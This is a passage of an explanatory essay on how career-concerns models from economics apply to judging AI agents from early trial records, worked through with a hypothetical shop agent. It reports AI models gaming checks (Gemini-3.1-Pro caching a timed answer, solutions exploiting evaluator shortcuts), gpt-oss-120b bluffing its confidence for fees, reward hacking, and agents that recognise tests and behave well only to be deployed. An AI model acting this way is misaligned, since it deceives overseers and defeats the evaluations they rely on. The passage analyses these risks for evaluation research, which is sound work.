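Li and colleagues compared these signals with results from the same runs, not with later outcomes. Two of the measures are also partly calculated from the scores they are supposed to explain, so some correlation with the final score is automatic. One rewards high scores early in the run, and the other includes the share of the best score that remains at the end. A better test would calculate the measures on one set of tasks and see if they predict results on other tasks, or predict whether the finished work still performs well months later.

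Process scores that depend on an automatic checker also inherit its weaknesses. Of the 252 best solutions that Li and colleagues reviewed, 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation and only three contained a new idea. In one of the further runs, Gemini-3.1-Pro was supposed to speed up a calculation, but it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timed test began.

Transect, the log-reading software from Pilditch and colleagues, describes the process without scoring it. In their example of a machine-learning research project, a language model labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by type of activity. It labeled only two as forming hypotheses. That might be a useful warning about the quality of the research, or the labels might have missed thinking done during other activities.

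The labeling model gave the same label in all five passes for 82% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues note that this shows the labels are repeatable, but that showing they are correct would require a comparison with human judgments. Their example includes neither that comparison nor a test of whether runs with more hypothesis-forming produce research that holds up better.

Another of their checks comes closer to measuring a known fault. They could confirm 20 of the agent's 46 references in public registries, compared with 60 of the 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented, but a reader can look it up without waiting to see how the research fares. The shop's owner can make similar immediate checks, such as whether the stock on the shelf matches the agent's count.

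### Some runs still have to be long

An early measure is trustworthy only if someone has compared it with late results. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are very valuable for this purpose. Learning the index's weights from experiments is more demanding, because it requires at least as many long experiments as the index has measures. The shop's index has two measures, so it would need at least two comparisons between agents, and chance would make an estimate from so few nearly worthless.

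The long experiments also have to resemble the cases the index will be used to judge. An index learned from changes to notifications can be very inaccurate for changes to ranking, and one learned from agents that only answer customers could be just as inaccurate for agents that choose suppliers. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so their long records contain few examples of what a disaster looks like in its first month.

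A vendor could keep each model running in some shops for a full year, even after releasing a better one. The results would always describe an older model, but they would show whether the index's weights change much from one model to the next. If the weights stayed roughly the same across several models, the owner could rely on them more for the latest one. She can also test the index before the year is over by using January's measures to predict profit in March. If that prediction is badly wrong, she has little reason to believe the one for December.

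## What do career-concerns models say about judging by an early record?

If the shop owner were trying out a human manager, career concerns would give the manager a reason to work unusually hard in January, because his later pay would depend on that month's result.

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, trace the idea of career concerns to papers from 1980 and 1981 by Eugene Fama and by Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, who saw these concerns as a way to keep managers working in their employers' interests. Bengt Holmström showed in a 1982 model, reprinted as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), that career concerns can help or harm the employer. What is good for a manager's reputation may be only weakly related to what is good for the firm's profits.

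### Three months of effort

Holmström's model adds one term to the simple learning model:

result = ability + effort + noise

Nobody knows the manager's ability, including the manager. Only he sees how hard he works, and working harder is unpleasant for him. Employers compete for him, so at the start of each month they pay him whatever they expect him to produce. He gets no bonus for a good month, but a good result raises their estimate of his ability and therefore his later pay.

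Suppose a worker is employed for three months, ability and noise each have a variance of 1, and he values later pay as much as present pay. Effort of a costs him the equivalent of a²/2 in pay, so the marginal cost of effort is a. When employers estimate his ability, they give the result a weight of 1/2 after one month and each result a weight of 1/3 after two months.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
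|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in month 2 pay per extra unit of output | 1/2 | | |
| Rise in month 3 pay per extra unit of output | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Effort | 5/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

The worker increases his effort until the burden of a little more would equal what it adds to his later pay, so his effort equals the sum of the figures above.

His effort falls partly because he has fewer paydays left and partly because employers already know more about him. A surprise in his first result changes the next month's pay by half the size of the surprise, but one in his twelfth would change it by only a thirteenth. Noise also weakens the incentive. With the noise variance of 4 we assumed for the shop, his efforts would be about 0.37, 0.17 and 0.

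The efficient level of effort is 1, because a unit of effort produces a unit of output. In the three-month example, his effort is always below that level. If he expected to work for twelve months, though, his effort would start at 2.1, stay above 1 for four months and then fall towards zero. This is the pattern Chevalier and Ellison attribute to Holmström, in which managers may work too hard when young and slack off when old.

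Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, points out that one formula in the printed version of the model starts counting the benefits of effort a period too early. In this example, the uncorrected formula would give efforts of 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3, so the manager would work in the last month for no reward. The correction doesn't change the model's general conclusions.

### Observers who expect the effort are not misled

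Employers can work out the manager's incentive as well as he can, so they know he will put in effort of 5/6 in the first month and subtract that from the result before judging his ability. If he is an average manager with average luck, he produces 5/6 and they correctly conclude that he is average. Their estimate is as accurate as it would be if the result depended only on ability and luck.

Although his effort impresses nobody, he still has to work hard to avoid looking worse than he is. If he rested in the first month, employers would still subtract 5/6, so they would underestimate his ability by 5/12 in the second month and 5/18 in the third. This would cost him about 0.69 in pay, while resting would save him only about 0.35 in effort. Economists call this signal jamming, because he tries to distort the signal that observers use, even though in equilibrium they allow for the distortion.

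An observer who forgets about effort sees an average result of 5/6, gives it a weight of 1/2, and overestimates the manager's ability by 5/12, which is a large error when the standard deviation of ability is 1. After the second month, her estimate is still 7/18 too high. She then expects 7/18 in the third month and gets zero on average, so she may conclude that the manager's ability has declined.

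Her error doesn't affect the ranking of managers who have the same incentives, because she overestimates all of them equally. But suppose she compares two equally able managers, one who has three months ahead of him and one who is about to retire and so puts in no career-driven effort. She will rate the first 5/12 higher on average.

### When ability keeps changing

If a manager's ability is fixed, the incentive disappears once employers know that ability well. Holmström also considered a manager whose ability keeps changing. Employers never finish learning about him, so he always has a reputation to maintain.

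In the earlier shop example with the slower drift, the drift has a variance of 0.02 a month and the noise has a variance of 4. Once the owner's uncertainty has settled, an extra dollar of profit raises the manager's pay by 6.8 cents the next month, 6.4 cents the month after and 5.9 cents the month after that. If he works indefinitely, these amounts add up to exactly one dollar. A perfectly patient manager would therefore put in the efficient effort of 1, although Heinsalu notes that the manager's total utility is then infinite, so his best choice is technically undefined.

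An impatient manager does less, because much of the reward arrives late. If each month's pay is worth a fraction β of the previous month's to him, and employers give each new result a weight of k, his steady effort is

effort = βk / (1 − β(1 − k))

| Monthly variance of the drift | Effort when β = 0.99 | Effort when β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Faster drift in the manager's ability makes him work harder, because recent results count for more and his effort is rewarded sooner. It also leaves the owner permanently less certain of how good he is. His effort no longer changes from month to month, though, so she doesn't have to correct for a decline.

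### Borrowing from later months

A manager can improve January's result by working harder, which produces something of value, or by moving profit from later months, which can leave the shop worse off.

Suppose he runs the shop for a year, and each month the owner pays him what she expects him to produce. With a noise variance of 4 and no drift, an extra dollar of profit in January raises his pay by 20 cents in February, 17 cents in March and gradually less each month through December, for a total of $1.23. He can use discounts to add $300 to January's profit, but they will cost the shop $450 in December, when it is too late to hurt his pay. The discounts raise his total pay for the year by about $370 and cost the shop a net $150.

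An owner who knows about this temptation will subtract $300 from January's profit and estimate his ability correctly. But he will still offer the discounts, because she would subtract the $300 even if he didn't, and would then underestimate him. Jeremy Stein described the same problem in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), where managers who care about the current share price inflate current earnings at the expense of later ones. Investors expect this and aren't fooled, but managers still sacrifice the later earnings.

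Narayanan (1985) showed that a manager may choose quick profits over better long-term projects to improve his reputation, and so his wages, sooner. The result holds only if the manager has private information about his decisions. If the owner could see that an early profit came from discounts, she could allow for that when judging him, and he would gain nothing from offering them.

Narayanan found that the incentive is weaker when the manager has more experience, a longer contract or a riskier firm. The learning model suggests that this is because one result barely changes the reputation of a manager with a long record, and is weak evidence of ability in a business with very variable profits. A long contract can also delay the next change in pay until the harm has become visible. So the incentive is strongest for a new manager in a steady business whose pay is about to be reviewed, which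 is also when an owner would most like to rely on the record.

A manager may prefer short projects even if he can't manipulate their results. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* models investment funds in which short-term strategies reveal a manager's skill sooner. This appeals to new managers because they can build on a good result and leave the business after a bad one. Many unskilled newcomers therefore choose short-term strategies, while a few skilled veterans make most of their gains from long-term ones. The paper reports that data on US mutual funds support these predictions. If the model is right, people who volunteer for a quick trial may be less able on average than those who choose slower work.

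### Copying other managers

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that concern for reputation can also make managers ignore what they know. As Chevalier and Ellison explain the model, "smart" managers receive related information about an investment, while "dumb" managers receive only noise. Conflicting information between two managers suggests that at least one is dumb.

In a simplified version of the model, half of all managers are smart. Two smart managers always get the same tip about whether to stock a new product, while any other pair gets the same tip half the time. If observers could see both tips, they would put the chance that the second manager is smart at 60% when the tips match and 33% when they differ.

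Now suppose observers see only what the managers do, and the second manager's tip contradicts the first manager's choice. Following his own tip would reveal the conflict and cut his reputation from 50% to 33%. If observers expect him to copy the first manager regardless of his tip, copying reveals nothing and his reputation stays at 50%. So he copies, and the owner loses a second opinion. If ten managers all stock the product, their choices may provide no more evidence than the first manager's choice alone.

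Other models predict different behavior. In Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole's model, managers know how good their own information is. Young managers act too boldly to show confidence in their information, while older ones avoid changing course because that would suggest their earlier decisions were wrong. In Jeffrey Zwiebel's model, managers of average ability stick to the usual methods because unusual ones increase their risk of being fired, while very good and very bad managers may prefer the unusual ones. An early record can therefore look too cautious or too bold, depending on what the manager knows and what observers can see.

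### Why a long relationship can discourage effort

*The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) describes a setting in which the future gives a manager a reason to shirk, rather than to work as in Holmström's model. The difference arises because the difficulty of the job is unknown, not the manager's talent. If he does badly, the owner may conclude that the job is hard and offer easier terms next time. Bhaskar and Mailath cite workplace studies going back to 1931 of workers who held back output to influence what the firm believed.

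In one of their numerical examples, a worker who works succeeds 75% of the time if the job is easy and 50% if it is hard. If he shirks, he succeeds 50% of the time if the job is easy and 25% if it is hard. Working therefore adds 25 percentage points to his chance of success in either job. If effort costs him c and the job lasts one period, he will work only if success is worth at least 4c more to him than failure.

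Suppose a job lasts two periods and is equally likely to be easy or hard. The owner expects effort from the agent, but the agent secretly shirks in the first period.

| Result of the first period | Owner's probability that the job is easy | Worker's probability that it is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 67% |
| Failure | 33% | 40% |

Either way, he is more optimistic than the owner by one fifteenth. The next contract pays him for a harder job than he believes he has, which is worth an extra c/15 to him. To stop him shirking, the owner must raise the first-period reward for success from 4c to about 4.27c.

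This problem gets worse in longer relationships, even though both sides gradually learn the truth about the job. With three periods, the gain from shirking in the first is at least 2c/15. The difference in beliefs shrinks by about 6% before the last period, but preventing shirking in the middle period takes a reward about 6% stronger, and a stronger reward makes the worker's optimism more valuable. With 16 periods, the gain is at least c, so the first reward must be at least twice as large as in a one-period job.

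Larger rewards for success make the worker's income riskier, and because he is risk-averse, the owner must pay him more on average. Bhaskar and Mailath prove that this extra cost grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship, but an extra period of effort brings no comparable growth in revenue. An owner who demands effort in every period of a long enough relationship will therefore lose money by doing so.

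Longer relationships don't always involve less effort, however. In the numerical example with a series of short-term employers and a 65% chance that the job is easy, the first employer asks for effort if the job will last one, two or four periods, but not if it will last three or five. The expected cost depends on which later employers will also ask for effort.

The result also requires that the owner can't commit to future terms, that she has all the bargaining power, and that good results are evidence of both effort and an easy job. The worker's opportunities elsewhere must not depend much on what people learn about this job. If a bad record would seriously hurt his prospects with other employers, he again has a reason to work, as in Holmström's model. Otherwise, a poor early record could reflect deliberate restraint, and an owner who missed this would underestimate the worker, whereas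 ignoring the extra effort in Holmström's model would lead her to overestimate him.

### Ratings that motivate

An owner may want a record to encourage effort as well as measure ability, and these aims can conflict. In the three-month example, suppose employers can see only a published rating of the latest month's result. The manager's effort in the second month rises from 1/3 to 1/2, because his pay in the third month now depends entirely on the second month's result. His effort in the first month falls from 5/6 to 1/2. Employers also know less about his ability by the third month, when its remaining variance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

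In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) derive the rating that produces the most effort in the standard career-concerns model. It is a weighted sum of past results, but the weights differ from those that would best predict ability. They describe the rating as the sum of two processes, each of which can be updated using only its current value and the newest information. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that one process reflects the rater's belief and the other reflects the preferences of the person being rated.

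More effort now can therefore lower some future ratings. Since the rating is a weighted sum of past results, results of certain ages must have negative weights. For example, if a score compares recent months with older ones, a strong old month lowers the score by making the recent months look worse.

Anyone who uses such a rating to predict performance has to know how the agency constructs it. Employers in the model know this, so they can convert the rating into the best available estimate of ability. An owner who took the rating at face value as a measure of ability could reward the wrong person.

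### Evidence from fund managers

Chevalier and Ellison tested some of these ideas on 453 managers of US mutual funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he or she lost a fund and then either disappeared from the industry data or managed less money. Terminations occurred in 15.5% of the manager-years in the sample.

When a fund manager of average age, about 44, did ten percentage points worse in a year, the chance of termination rose by about seven points. For a manager ten years younger, it rose by 14 points. We would expect this if fund companies know less about younger managers and so learn more from each result. But Chevalier and Ellison point out that older managers might just be more entrenched, or that companies might fire managers with bad results to please investors, whatever they believe about the managers' skill.

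Bad results also raised the risk of termination much more than good results lowered it. For managers under 45, the estimates imply that trailing the market by five percentage points instead of matching it raised the chance of termination by about 8.6 points, while beating it by five lowered the chance by only 1.6. An even bet between these two outcomes would therefore add about 3.5 points to a manager's risk of losing the job, even though its average return would match the market's. There was no clear asymmetry for older managers.

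Among 35-year-old managers who trailed the market, those whose holdings were one standard deviation more unconventional had a 4.5-percentage-point higher chance of termination than others with the same returns. Among those who beat the market, the estimated increase was two percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. Younger managers held more conventional portfolios and took less risk unrelated to the overall market.

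That is consistent with young managers protecting their reputations by staying close to the crowd, and it counts against the prediction that they will be too bold. It isn't proof, because Chevalier and Ellison had no data on the managers' bonus contracts, which may also have encouraged caution. "Termination" also includes people who left voluntarily. A fund's results for the year might include the new manager's losses, but where Chevalier and Ellison knew the month of the change, the poor returns came almost entirely from before it.

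The study doesn't measure effort, and evidence on whether effort fades is less direct. Chevalier and Ellison cite work by Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, who found that firms tie chief executives' pay more closely to results as the executives approach retirement. Firms might do this to replace a fading career incentive. But a study of managers at a single company found that bonuses depended more on performance for less senior managers. Both findings are weak tests of the theory because, in some versions of it, career incentives and bonuses strengthen each other, so either finding could fit.

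Actual careers also depend on more than the record. *Performance Isn't Everything* (Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche, 2020) finds that past performance largely determines fund managers' careers, but that women are less likely than men to be promoted and have shorter tenures, other things being equal. In Holmström's model, a manager can raise his later pay only through his results. If employers also respond to things he can't change, his results may affect his pay less, which would give him less reason to work.

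### What the models assume

Holmström's observers know how much effort to subtract because they know how much the manager dislikes effort, what he plans to do and how much he cares about later pay. Suppose instead that half of managers intend to leave after the first month and put in no effort, while the others put in 5/6 as before. An observer who can't tell them apart might subtract the average, 5/12. She would then overestimate those who stay by about 0.21 and underestimate those who leave by the same amount. More first-month data on other managers wouldn't tell her which kind this one is.

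Holmström's model also assumes that managers know no more about their own ability than employers do, and that effort adds the same amount to everyone's output. If able managers got more out of each hour, effort would vary with ability, and employers could no longer judge ability by subtracting the same amount from everyone's output.

The results on pay depend on employers competing for the manager. If he received only half of any increase in his expected output, his efforts in the three-month example would halve to 5/12, 1/6 and 0. If the owner paid the same salary whatever she believed about his ability, and no other employer could see his record, the manager would have no career reason to work. He might still work out of pride or habit, but the model doesn't include those motives.

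Finally, the worker must be the one who benefits later, and must care about that benefit now. If he valued each month's pay at half the previous month's, his efforts would be 1/3, 1/6 and 0. If he gave no weight to the future, he would have no career reason to work harder in January or to borrow from December.

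## Do career-concerns models fit AI agents?

An AI model earns no wage, so Holmström's model doesn't literally apply to it. But training and selection can produce an agent that behaves as if it had career concerns, and the company that sells the agent does have them.

### Selection in place of a wage

Developers train models towards behavior that scores well, and keep the versions that do best on evaluations. This can favor agents that look good in tests, even if no agent represents a later reward. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this to how weeds came to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. It also cites an experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from replicating fast by checking for it in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other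 episodes.

Suppose the shop agent's vendor tries ten versions for a month each and keeps the most profitable. As before, in thousands of dollars, ability has a variance of 1 and monthly noise a variance of 4. The versions also differ in how much profit they borrow from later months during the trial, which has a variance of 0.5. The winner will beat the average by about $3,610, of which $660 is ability, $330 is borrowed profit and the rest is noise. If the vendor tested each version in enough shops for the noise to average out, the winner would have $1,260 of extra ability and $630 of borrowed profit. Testing in more shops therefore finds a better agent, but it also selects more strongly for borrowing.

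The behavior of a version selected for its trial results needn't fade by November, as the effort of Holmström's manager does, because its habits don't depend on a future reward. This persistence helps the shop if the habit is careful bookkeeping and hurts it if the habit is deep discounts. The owner would also find the behavior harder to correct for, because she can work out a manager's incentives herself but would have to know how the vendor selected the version.

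### The vendor's career

The vendor's incentives are much closer to Holmström's model. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) treats an agent's effort as computing and other costs. A vendor that gave its agent extra computing during trials would be doing what the manager does in January. The owner could ask how much computing the agent used, which is easier to measure than human effort, but more computing doesn't always mean better work. The same paper notes that charging by the token gives agents a reason to write unnecessarily long answers.

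Companies have tuned products for tests before. Kovařík and colleagues list smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after an update.

Unlike Holmström's manager, the vendor probably knows much more about its agent's ability than the shop owner does, because it can run the agent thousands of times before any customer sees it. The shop owner should therefore wonder why the vendor chose the tests it published.

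Some models of AI labor markets don't account for misleading benchmarks. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), for example, simulates a market in which paid work and benchmark scores both change an agent's public reputation, but each benchmark score equals the agent's true skill.

### Many copies, new versions

Each manager has his own record, but all copies of an agent share one. In the earlier example, pooling results from a hundred shops raised the weight on January's record from 0.20 to 0.49. If the vendor's price follows customers' estimate of the agent's ability, an extra dollar of January profit per shop raises February's price by 49 cents per shop instead of 20. The vendor's incentive is stronger than a single manager's, although it fades sooner because customers learn faster. The incentive also depends on customers sharing their results, and a vendor could neglect one small shop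 without much risk to its reputation.

If the vendor freezes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), a record from January still describes the same model in October, though the agent's notes and tools may have changed. Once a new version replaces that model, the record describes only the old one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not fixed at the moment of delegation.

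An agent that can replace its identity also has less incentive to behave well. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either protect its reputation or exploit it once and start again with a poor or new one. Suppose an established agent earns $500 a month more than a newcomer, a newcomer catches up steadily over a year, and a new identity costs $100. Starting again costs about $3,100, so misconduct pays if it brings in more than that. If a newcomer catches up in two months, the threshold falls to about $600.

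A good reputation can also increase the temptation to misbehave, because customers trust the agent with more money. One remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if it does, but Gatta and colleagues note that this also makes honest work more expensive. Their main application is to anonymous agents in blockchain markets, whereas a large developer can't easily abandon its own name, even though it can easily retire a model.

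### An agent that reports its own confidence

Before giving the agent a job, the shop owner may also ask it how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this over two rounds. In the experimental version, each task is worth $1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but costs her 50 cents of effort, or pay the agent 10 cents to try.

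The agent privately learns whether its chance of success on a task is 85% or 15%, then reports one of those figures. Able agents have an 85% chance on four tasks in five, and less able agents on one in five. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has. She is better off hiring it if its chance of success is above 60%, and she sees a result only if she hires it.

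The table shows what she would see if she hired the agent whenever it reported 85%.

| Agent | Share of tasks it gets | Success on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Able and honest | 80% | 85% |
| Less able and honest | 20% | 85% |
| Able, always reports 85% | 100% | 71% |
| Less able, always reports 85% | 100% | 29% |

The two honest agents have the same success rate, so she can distinguish them only by how often they decline work. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every agent the same tasks, whether or not the agent expects to succeed.

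The main result is that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium when their reports affect their fees. If the user expected honesty, she would treat any failure after a confident report as bad luck. The agent would then report falsely, because doing so would earn a fee without harming its reputation.

How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the client would still trust it after a failure, it always reports high confidence. If one failure would end her trust and a success would preserve it, a bluff on a hard task earns the current fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. It then bluffs every time if it values the current fee at more than 85% of the next. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, and more often the more she trusts it. A good early record can therefore make an agent's later reports less reliable.

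An agent can also understate its confidence to avoid being hired, since the user then doesn't see it fail. In equilibrium, strategic agents do this on easy tasks only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. They told the model its true chance of success and varied the user's beliefs and the importance of the second round. In about 4,000 trials, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts it should always bluff, it did so 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to hire it.

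In a second experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

These experiments show that a model given an incentive to bluff for fees can act on it without further training, and that its confidence reports then become less useful. They don't show that AI agents normally bluff for fees. The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximize its payoff, so bluffing was close to following instructions. In over a third of the situations behind the 56% figure, the user wouldn't have hired the agent whatever it reported.

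### When the test leaves something out

In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI and claim that any optimized agent will neglect whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. They start from five axioms:

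- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality does.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.
- The number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools the agent can combine.

Suppose the shop owner cares equally about January's sales and the state of the records, but the test measures only sales. Let the value of each be the square root of the effort the agent puts into it. If the score and the owner's wishes influence the agent equally, it gives sales twice the weight of records, because sales count toward both. It then puts 80% of its effort into sales and 20% into records, instead of half into each, and the total value falls by about 5%.

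But the first four axioms don't guarantee any distortion. A test that gave one score, the total value of sales and records, would satisfy the second axiom because the score would have one dimension and quality two. An agent that maximized that score would still divide its effort exactly as the owner wanted. Wang and Huang correctly object that a single score loses most of the information about quality, but the agent doesn't need separate marks for every part of the job if the score values each part correctly.

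The proof relies on an added assumption that the score gives no weight to some dimensions. This is often realistic. January's profit gives almost no weight to records that the agent will need in December, so an agent trained on monthly profit may well neglect them. The problem is that the score omits something valuable, which a detailed evaluation could do even when a simple one does not.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools. Ten tools could mean 55 dimensions to check (one per tool and one per pair), and a hundred tools could mean 5,050. If testing budgets grow more slowly than this, the share of dimensions they cover falls towards zero. But that doesn't imply ever-greater distortion, as the shop example shows when extended to a job with many equally valuable parts.

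| Share of the job that the score covers | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 33% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

When the score covers nothing, it can't pull effort away from anything, and only the owner's wishes influence the agent. The loss could keep growing if the score gave each remaining part a larger weight, but the axioms don't require this. So the broad conclusion doesn't follow, though it is still sensible to look for neglect in whatever a test leaves out. Wang and Huang suggest a good experiment, giving the same model more tools to see whether the unmeasured parts of its work get worse.

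### If the agent can tell a test from real use

The agent considered so far may behave the same way in tests and in real use. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Long-term planning agents are systems designed to prefer plans they expect to serve a given goal better than the alternatives over a long period.

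Michael Cohen explained on a Center for AI Policy podcast that testers who want to know whether an agent would escape human control can't safely give it a real opportunity, so they have to use a fake one. An agent that recognizes the test can work out that it will be deployed only if it behaves well. Its good behavior then reveals little about what it would do with a real opportunity. Cohen added that years of success in testing weaker agents wouldn't help, since those agents might have passed only because they couldn't recognize the tests.

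The argument needs several conditions:

- The agent has a goal that extends beyond the test.
- That goal conflicts with what the principal wants.
- The agent can usually tell tests from real use.
- It understands that its conduct in the test affects whether it is deployed.
- It can behave well throughout the test without revealing the conflict in some other way.

Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless but says nobody knows how to verify which ones. He has also proposed an agent that values only rewards in its current session, so it would have no reason to behave well now in order to be deployed later. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", but they also cite controlled experiments in which models adjusted their behavior to evaluations.

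An example from Kovařík and colleagues shows how much the third condition matters. A company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and deploys it only if it never deliberately writes insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the company's. Suppose a misaligned assistant misbehaves on 1% of tasks but never on a test it recognizes.

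| Share of tests it recognizes | Chance that it is misaligned, given a perfect record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

The company can still learn a lot from the tests if the assistant recognizes only half of them, but it learns nothing from a perfect record if the assistant recognizes them all.

One reply to Cohen and colleagues is to make tests indistinguishable from real work. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a 2024 model in which the AI doesn't know whether it is being tested and can't remember earlier tests. In the model, with enough tests, misaligned agents either misbehave and get caught or behave well to avoid detection. Testers can start each copy of an AI model with no memory of previous tests, whereas human employees remember their probation.

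Suppose a misaligned assistant faces 1,000 tests and expects 10,000 real uses if it is deployed. It can't recognize any of the tests, so it chooses one rate of misbehavior for both, aiming to do as much damage as possible. Its best rate is about one task in a thousand. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if deployed it misbehaves about ten times instead of 10,000. The tests prevent nearly all of the harm, but after a perfect record there is still a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

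This reply depends on the tests remaining convincing as agents improve, which Cohen doubts. He and his coauthors would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners. The argument about testing isn't enough to show that such a ban is right, because that also depends on the ban's drawbacks and on whether anyone could enforce it.

### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Kovařík and colleagues (2025) described models' scores on tests of evaluation awareness as non-trivial but not particularly impressive. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognize when they are being evaluated. Their benchmark measures how reliably models distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use, and how easy each evaluation is to recognize.

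Other researchers read what a model writes while it works for signs that it recognizes a test. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count even tentative remarks that a situation might be a test. This approach can count suspicions that don't affect the model's behavior, and it misses any recognition that the model doesn't express.

A model that recognizes a test need not behave differently because of it. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the difference between its conduct in tests and in real use is

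difference = (share of tests recognized − share of real tasks mistaken for tests) × change in conduct

Suppose an agent misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it believes are tests and 5% of other tasks. If it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, it misbehaves on 1.8% of tests and 4.2% of real tasks. If believing a task was a test didn't change how it behaved, the two rates would be equal, no matter how well it recognized tests.

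The change could also go the other way. An agent that thinks a shop is simulated might take risks with the shop's money that it wouldn't take if it thought the shop was real. To measure the effect, testers have to change how much a task looks like a test while keeping everything else the same, and compare the agent's behavior.

### What a test result still shows

Success on a task is usually good evidence that an agent can do it, even if the agent knew it was being tested, because recognizing a test doesn't give an agent the ability to do something like reconcile a set of accounts. The exceptions are successes that come from luck, leaked answers or cheating, none of which requires the agent to recognize the test. But a success doesn't show that the agent will make the same effort later, particularly if the vendor supplied extra computing power for the trial.

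Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it can't. To conclude with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at a task less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested. The agent might succeed with better instructions, or if it stopped deliberately underperforming.

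Good conduct in a trial is weaker evidence than success because an agent that can behave well may not do so later. If the shop's agent pays every supplier on time during its January trial, the owner learns that it can manage the payments. She can be much less sure that it will still pay them on time in June, when nobody is about to review its work. To behave well only for the trial, the agent just needs to know that she will decide at the end of the month whether to keep it. It doesn't need to detect a simulation, because the trial is real work.

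## When should an agent be deployed if its results come late?

If the agent does well in January, the shop owner still can't be sure how it will do in June, but she has to decide whether to deploy it. She would learn more by testing it for longer, but if the agent is good, she would lose months of its work.

### What a test is worth

A test has value only if its result could change the owner's choice. Suppose a human manager runs the shop now, and the owner's best guess is that the agent would earn $500 a month less than the manager does. As in the earlier examples, the standard deviation is $1,000 a month for the agent's ability and $2,000 a month for luck. A newer model will replace the agent in 12 months. The vendor offers to test the agent in a second shop and to keep that shop's profits and losses, while the manager continues to run the owner's shop. The test would then take time but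 none of the owner's money.

Without a test, she should keep the manager. With one, she should switch only if her estimate of the agent's advantage ends up above zero. Before a test of n months, that future estimate follows a bell curve with a mean of μ = −0.5 and a variance of s² = n/(n + 4), in thousands of dollars a month. The test is worth

value = (12 − n) × [s φ(μ/s) + μ Φ(μ/s)]

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The term in brackets is her average gain in each month after the test, counting zero whenever she keeps the manager.

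| Months of testing | Chance that she switches | Average gain in each later month | Value of the test | Value if results come three months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | $30 | $330 | $240 |
| 2 | 19% | $62 | $620 | $430 |
| 3 | 22% | $84 | $750 | $503 |
| 4 | 24% | $100 | $800 | $499 |
| 5 | 25% | $112 | $780 | $450 |
| 6 | 26% | $121 | $730 | $360 |
| 8 | 27% | $135 | $540 | $130 |

Four months is the best length, and a second calculation confirms its value. A four-month record has a weight of one half, so the agent has to beat the manager by more than $500 a month on average to overcome her doubts. The four-month average has a mean of −$500 and a standard deviation of about $1,410, so this happens 24% of the time. When it does, her new estimate averages about $416 a month. The value is therefore 0.24 × $416 × 8 months, which is again about $800.

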